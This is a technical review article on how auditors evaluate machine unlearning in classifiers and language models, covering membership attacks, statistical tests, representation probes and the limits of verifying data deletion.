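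The paper counts 2,400 models, but the runs it describes seem to add up to about 160 (40 fine-tuning and 120 unlearning). These runs took little compute because all the models shared one pretrained starting point and needed at most 1,300 examples. If the forgotten material was in the pretraining data, every never-trained model needs its own pretraining run. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a 2023 model. At that price, 20 never-trained models would cost more than $2 billion.

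### Swapping forgotten and unseen examples

A membership attack can beat chance even against a never-trained model, if the forgotten examples happen to look more like training data than the unseen examples do. This biases the many studies that use the attack's accuracy directly as a measure of unlearning. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes the bias with a game modelled on those in cryptography. An adversary receives an unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or an equally large unseen set, and guesses which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forgotten" for the two sets.

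The full definition averages the advantage over every possible division of the data, which would take far too many training runs, so the SWAP test uses only two. The tester trains a model on the retained data and set A, unlearns A, and measures the advantage with set B as the unseen examples. The tester then swaps A and B, repeats the procedure, and averages the two signed results.

Exact retraining uses only the retained data, so swapping the roles of A and B does not affect the final model. An attack that calls 60% of A and 50% of B "forgotten" has an advantage of +10 points when A is the forget set and −10 when B is, which average to zero. If an unlearning method gives +16 and −2 instead, the average of 7 points cannot come from the attack's bias toward A. It can still come partly from the random seeds, because the average under exact retraining is exactly zero only over many training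 runs.

Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as one minus the advantage of the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 and selective synaptic dampening 0.888. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587, which they attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks. A high score may therefore mean that unlearning worked or that the attack was weak. The test also saves little money when applied to language models, because it replaces the never-trained model with a second original model.

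### Split-half dependence

In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluate unlearning without any extra training runs. Their method, split-half dependence evaluation, needs one unlearned model and a batch of forgotten examples.

1. Run the batch through the model and record its internal activations, usually from the layer just before the output. Divide the examples at random into two equal halves.
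2. Pair each example in the first half with one in the second, and compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between paired observations.
3. Shuffle the second half 200 times to get 200 HSIC values.
4. Do the same for two reference batches, one of retained training examples and one of unseen examples.
5. Use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to find which reference batch has the more similar set of values. The unlearning counts as successful if it is the unseen batch.

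For *n* pairs,

HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)²,

where *K* and *L* contain the kernel similarities within the first and second halves, *H* subtracts averages, and the trace adds up the diagonal entries. If the pairs are the heights and weights of the same people, HSIC is high because people of similar height tend to have similar weights.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training creates dependence between the outputs for training examples, because each example helps set the weights that determine the outputs for the others. Unseen examples lack this influence. In a trained network, HSIC was significantly higher for training examples than for unseen ones (*p* = 5 × 10⁻¹¹). In a network with random weights, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

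The algebra suggests a simpler explanation for the difference. The pairs are random, so partners have no natural connection for HSIC to find. Averaged over all shuffles, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is approximately

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/*n*,

where *a* and *b* are the average similarities within the two halves. No term compares an example in one half with an example in the other. The method probably detects how widely the activations are spread, which training can change by pushing different classes apart. That can still be a useful signal, but it is not evidence of dependence between particular examples.

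Zhang and colleagues checked the method on never-trained models, where they knew which batches were unseen. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per batch, the new method had an F1 score of 0.95 on a ResNet-18 network, compared with 0.70 for MMD. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1.) On a smaller network, the new method scored only 0.66.

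The next table gives the results for unlearned ResNet-18 models. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forgotten pictures. Unroll is designed to reverse those pictures' effect on the weights. The sparsity method trains on retained data while pushing weights toward zero.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | Membership attack success | Forgotten batches classified as unseen |
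|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize Unroll, which does as well as retraining under the membership attack but fails their test. Accuracy already suggests this failure, since Unroll does much better on the forgotten pictures than a model never trained on them. The random-label result casts more doubt on the test itself. The random-label model is almost as accurate on forgotten pictures as on retained ones (98.8%), a clear trace of having learned them, yet the test classifies 83% of the forgotten batches as unseen.

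The method also needs hundreds of forgotten examples that resemble both reference batches. Pictures of one person are more alike than those in a random batch, which changes the spread of the activations whether or not the model trained on them. Sometimes the two reference batches do not differ significantly, so the method is inconclusive. When there is a result, it has no p-value, so the auditor does not know how often it would be wrong.

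### When a failed attack looks like forgetting

Counting every example that a membership attack misses as forgotten produces an error that *Statistical MIA* (2026) calls illusory forgetting. Suppose an attack flags 60% of training examples and 20% of unseen examples as training data. It will miss 40% of the forget set if the model has forgotten nothing and 80% if the model has forgotten everything. An auditor who knows these two rates can correct for them. If the attack misses 56% of the forget set, which is two fifths of the way from 40% to 80%, the estimated forgetting rate is 40%.

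*Statistical MIA* applies similar reasoning without training an attack. It treats the forget set as a mixture in which a share α of the examples looks unseen and the rest look like training data. The data for each example are gradients from the model's last layer. If μ_F, μ_T and μ_U are the average kernel features of the forgotten, training and unseen examples, the estimate is

α = ⟨μ_F − μ_T, μ_U − μ_T⟩ / ‖μ_U − μ_T‖²,

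limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a single number as the feature and averages of 10 for training examples, 4 for unseen ones and 7 for forgotten ones, α is 0.5. The auditor resamples the examples to get an interval for α. The calculation took about nine seconds in one experiment, compared with 41 minutes to train one of the many extra models that attacks like U-LiRA need.

The evidence for the kernel method's accuracy is weaker than it looks. In one CIFAR-10 test, the researchers left 5% of the pictures out of training. The kernel method estimated an α of 87%, while the best conventional attack correctly classified 67% of the pictures. These figures aren't directly comparable, because α describes the whole group and the attack's score is based on individual pictures. All the pictures tested were unseen, so the correct α was 100%, and a method that always returned 100% would have been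 exactly right.

A mixture of two groups also cannot represent unlearning that goes too far, as it did with the random strings in PaLM 2. If the forgotten average in the example were −5, the formula would give 2.5. *Statistical MIA* would reduce this to 1, which means complete forgetting, even though the examples would look nothing like unseen ones.

### Retained, forgotten or never seen

SVELA, a competition at the language-technology campaign EVALITA 2026, tested whether auditors can tell forgotten facts from unseen ones without a never-trained model. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters learned about fictional actors in four languages, then unlearned some of the material through one of five methods. Entrants had to classify each actor as retained, forgotten or never seen, and in a second task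 they did the same for individual facts.

The organizers averaged the F1 scores for the three classes. The best average was 0.356 for actors and 0.335 for facts. Guessing randomly in proportion to the class sizes would score about 0.333, whatever the sizes.

Savelli and colleagues explain the results by saying that unlearning makes a model respond to forgotten facts much as it responds to unseen ones. That cannot be the whole explanation. An entrant who recognized every retained actor and guessed between the other two classes would score about two thirds overall. The best entry's F1 score for retained actors alone was only 0.67, compared with 0.64 for guessing, so it hardly recognized even the actors the models were supposed to remember. One likely reason is that the labelled data, as described in *Ita-Lib at SVELA* (Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero, 2026), contained questions but no answers.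 The entries relied on internal signals and did not check whether the model gave the right fact.

Yassine and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. When it could not separate forgotten actors from unseen ones, they inferred that unlearning had made the two alike, which is the mistake *Statistical MIA* warns about. Only 14% of the cases their classifier labelled as forgotten had been forgotten, close to the 13% share of forgotten cases in the training data. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, used statistics of the models' raw output scores and concluded that they are a useful signal. With the larger model, however, their averages were 0.33 for actors and 0.28 for facts, no better than guessing.

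### What an auditor can conclude

If several edited models leak in about 4% of their answers and several never-trained models in about 2%, the auditor can conclude that the unlearning method leaves excess leakage on this dataset and forget set. Extending that conclusion to other data requires new evidence. When Triantafillou and colleagues applied the competition's methods to handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the methods still beat established ones.

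With one never-trained model, the auditor can conclude that the edited model leaks more than that particular reference. The 4% leak rate matters to a person whose details leak, whatever its cause. But to attribute the extra two points to the forgotten data, the auditor needs to estimate how much leak rates vary between seeds. Smaller models can provide a rough estimate, though larger models may vary more or less. Tu and colleagues found that unlearning methods ranked the same across dataset sizes, which supports using small experiments to choose a method but not to estimate how much a particular model leaks.

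Without a never-trained model, the auditor can compare the 4% with a fixed ceiling but cannot tell how much of it comes from guessing. A developer can partly solve this problem by writing 200 similar fictitious facts before training and adding a random 100 of them to the training data. After the developer unlearns those 100, the auditor compares how often the model produces facts from each half. If the unlearning was perfect, the model contains no trace of the random choice, so the auditor can get a valid p-value from one model by shuffling the labels that mark which facts were added. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit of image classifiers relies on the same kind of random choice. The test result applies only to the planted facts, and a real person's data may be harder to remove.

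## What a passed output test leaves unknown

Suppose an edited model passes an equivalence test against several models never trained on the removed material, with thousands of answers and a tolerance the auditor chose in advance. The auditor then has good evidence about the tested prompts and sampling settings, and about the quantity the statistic measures. A different kind of prompt may still bring out the removed material, or the model may hold it in a form that the tested answers do not reveal. The answers also cannot show how the developer produced the model.

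### Prompts outside the test

The null hypothesis covers only the set of prompts the tester samples from, so even a large random sample gives no information about prompts outside that set. For example, a ROME edit could pass a test that used only one direction of a fact and still produce the old fact when prompted in the other direction.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, measured how much the apparent success of unlearning depends on staying close to the forget set. Their concern is copyright and safety, where a developer may want to remove what a model learned from a text as well as the text itself. Someone who asks for the removal of a novel might expect the model to get worse at fan fiction about it, for instance. They built a set of derived sentences for each forget set:

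1. Train the original model further on the forget set, to get a second model.
2. Continue sentences from the forget set, then rephrase the results repeatedly. Favor words that the second model prefers, and push each sentence's embedding away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep fluent sentences that the extra training made clearly more probable and that are unusually far from their nearest neighbors in the forget set.

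The rise in probability is the evidence that a sentence contains something a model can learn from the forget set. Jia and colleagues then used NPO or RMU to make Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr models unlearn one of three kinds of material. They compared scores on the forget set and the derived sentences using seven common metrics, for 126 comparisons in total. In the table, a difference is large if the two average scores were more than half a standard deviation apart.

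| Unlearned material | Derived text looks less forgotten | Derived text looks more forgotten | No large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| Biological weapons text | 15 | 7 | 20 |

A good score on the forget set is therefore a poor guide to scores on derived text, at least for the novel. But the study did not test a model that had never been trained on the novel, so the scores do not show how much of the gap is residual behavior. Language models wrote the derived sentences, and a model that had never seen the novel might also predict them better than the novelist's own. An earlier experiment with real fan fiction has a similar problem, because the researchers had also trained the model on the fan fiction and left it out of the forget set. Perfect unlearning of the novel would not have removed what the model learned from the fan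 fiction.

Testing more prompts is a good response to this criticism, although no list of prompts is complete. An auditor can add derived sentences, paraphrases and reversed questions, and use them all to compare the edited model with one never trained on the removed data. Jia and colleagues limit their criticism to the removal of knowledge. They do not expect the metrics to cover derived text when a developer only has to delete exact records, such as a person's contact details.

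### Influence through other inputs

A model can lose direct access to a piece of information and still respond to other information correlated with it. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, using models that make predictions from tables of personal data. As a stand-in for unlearning, they removed one input feature, such as smoking, and retrained the model.

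One test for a removed attribute's influence starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. The tester changes the removed attribute, adjusts the attributes that depend on it, and measures how much the prediction moves. Holding some of those attributes fixed isolates the effect of a single path. In a heart-disease model retrained without the smoking attribute, smoking appeared to have almost no influence according to two standard measures of feature importance, but the causal test found a substantial influence through blood pressure and body mass index.

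Opposite effects can also cancel. In data on drug use, education seemed to matter little overall because it lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it through extraversion. If the two effects were −6 and +5 percentage points, the total would be −1. In a population where education had no connection with extraversion, the total would be −6. An average can hide differences between groups as well. In income data, age had a moderate influence overall but was dominant among people under 40.

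A test that compares average leak rates can also pass when the models differ. If the edited model's leak rate is six percentage points higher than the never-trained model's on half the forgotten authors and six points lower on the other half, the averages are equal. Testing each author separately, or adding up the squared differences across authors, would reveal these differences.

The retrained model in the heart-disease result never received smoking as an input, so it is a kind of never-trained model, and a two-sample test would be right to pass a model that matched it. The result counts as a failure of unlearning only if the goal is to remove every effect of smoking on the predictions, which is stricter than matching a retrained model. The result also depends on the causal graph. Mazhar and Galhotra knew the correct graph for the partly synthetic heart data but had only rough hypotheses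 for the two real datasets. Their method examines only the model's predictions, so it is also an output test, with more carefully chosen inputs.

### Traces inside the model

Testing a model on more prompts cannot settle whether the removed material still affects its internal computations. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, looked for traces of removed data inside small neural networks trained on ten tabular datasets. They applied gradient ascent, NegGrad+, finetuning and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on retained records and disagree on forgotten ones. They used each method to make the networks forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the records.

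All four methods passed the output checks. On average, a membership attack performed within five percentage points of chance, and accuracy on other records was largely preserved. These checks are weaker than a two-sample test against a model never trained on the removed records, which might have found a difference in the outputs as well.

Cosma and Finke then compared representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each record just before its output layer. Their main statistic is

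M₂ = average similarity for forgotten records − median similarity for retained records,

where similarity is the cosine similarity between a record's representations in the unlearned and never-trained networks. A negative value means that the unlearned network matches the never-trained one less closely on the forgotten records than on the retained ones. The original and never-trained networks started from the same random weights, because otherwise two networks can arrange the same information in different ways.

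For each method and forget-set size, there were 100 values of M₂, from ten datasets with ten random seeds each. Values from one dataset tend to be alike, just as answers to one prompt do. A mixed-effects model allows for this by writing each value as

M₂ for dataset *d* and seed *s* = μ + *u_d* + *e_ds*,

where μ is the overall average, *u_d* is a shift shared by all runs on dataset *d*, and *e_ds* is the remaining noise. The null hypothesis is μ = 0.

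The average gap was negative in all 12 conditions and significant in ten. Ten datasets are few for this kind of model, but the same ten conditions were significant in a rank test on the dataset averages. Holm's correction for 12 tests would leave five conditions significant, including those for all four methods at the largest forget-set size.

The gaps are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and may partly result from how M₂ is calculated. Suppose five retained records have similarities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.994, and five forgotten records have the same values. The median is 0.999 and the average is 0.998, so M₂ is −0.001 even though the groups are identical. When Cosma and Finke used averages for both groups, the number of significant conditions in a simpler pooled test fell from 12 to three, and five gaps changed sign. They also found that M₂ was close to zero for pairs of never-trained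 networks, but those networks had different starting weights, so the check could have missed a bias of 0.001.

The result also depended on batch size. The main experiments used the whole training set for every update, but with small batches, which are far more common in practice, the gap became positive for three methods and was not significant for the fourth. *RULER* is therefore weak evidence that the networks remembered the forgotten records, though it shows how a representation can differ even when a model passes the usual output checks.

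### Recovering a forgotten class

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger traces in image classifiers that had unlearned whole categories. The paper uses a linear probe, which keeps the network's representations fixed and trains a new output layer on them. The probe's training data included labelled pictures from the forgotten category. The table gives accuracy on that category after one category was removed from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

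| Model | CIFAR-10, normal output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, normal output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% | 74% | 75% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92% | 0% | 79% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Never-trained | 0% | 77% | 0% | 85% |

After unlearning with random labels, the CIFAR-10 network never gave the right category for images from the forgotten category, yet the probe recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. This can happen because a change to the output layer can alter the network's answer without altering the representation. The output layer multiplies the representation by a set of weights for each category and picks the category with the highest total. If a picture of an airplane has the representation (1, 0) and the weights for "airplane" are (1, 0), the total is 1. Changing the weights to (−1, 0) makes the total −1, so the network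 picks another category. When Gao, Unal and colleagues allowed the random-label method to change only the output layer, it still brought CIFAR-10 accuracy on the forgotten category to zero, with slightly better accuracy on the rest.

A probe can do well without any memory of the forgotten category, which is a strong defense of output tests. A model that has never seen an airplane still learns features from other pictures that help in recognizing airplanes. The last row of the table gives the probe accuracy for such a model as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, the random-label model exceeds this baseline by 15 points and NegGrad+ falls below it. On CIFAR-100, none of the seven unlearning methods exceeds it. But the baseline does not explain all the results, because in the study's four other settings, which have several forgotten categories or a harder collection of pictures, every method left a higher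 probe accuracy than a model never trained on the forgotten categories had.

### When a hidden difference matters

If users see only a model's answers, a trace that never affects an answer does them no harm. Cosma and Finke report no exploitable risk in that case for their tabular networks. They see a risk when a company also releases representations, such as through an embedding service, because outsiders could use them to infer whose records the model was trained on. Anyone with the weights can train a probe. Later changes, such as training the model further for an unrelated purpose, can also bring removed behavior back. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has more reason to test the model's internals than one who only answers queries.

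Removing internal traces can make the outputs worse. Gao, Unal and colleagues tied each category's output weights to the average representation of its pictures, so that a method could not succeed by changing the output layer alone. With random labels on CIFAR-10, this lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten category from 92% to 86%, but it raised normal accuracy on that category from 0% to 81%, a much worse result for a user who wanted the category gone.

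Internal tests have the same weaknesses as output tests. The result can depend on which statistic and reference the tester chooses, much as forget quality depends on the wording of the reference answer. A difference from the never-trained model may be a side effect of the unlearning procedure, like the stylistic traces that classifiers detect in text.

### Why a finished model cannot prove its history

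Even complete access to the weights would not prove that the developer deleted someone's data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that training with or without a given example can lead to the same weights, up to a small numerical error. Each training step averages the updates from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For instance, two examples that would change a weight by 2 and 6 have an average update of 4, as do two others that would change it by 3 and 5.

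A dishonest developer could avoid unlearning altogether by forging the training log. The developer replaces each logged batch that contains the person's record with a batch that produces almost the same update. The new log then describes a plausible training run without the record, even though the model has not changed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to verify the unlearning process, because neither the final weights nor a log of the training steps is enough.

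Later work makes this kind of forgery look harder. Repeating a training step with the same data gives slightly different results, because hardware and software introduce small errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this variation and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who recomputes the logged steps could detect them.

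*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) studies how rare suitable substitutes are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of data points that match a given update to within ε shrinks in proportion to ε, and eventually to ε^*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each data point. With ten values, halving a small enough ε makes this volume about 1,000 times smaller. A forger can still search for such points, but Dixit and colleagues expect them to look unusual. An auditor could then use a two-sample test to compare the batches in the log with ordinary data.

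Both replies require the training log, so they do not help an auditor who can only query the model. Defenders of output tests can answer that a model's training history is irrelevant to residual behavior. If a model gives out a private phone number no more often than a model never trained on it would, the number's owner is equally protected from the model's answers whether or not the developer deleted the record. But a passed output test does not show that a developer who promised to delete the record did so.
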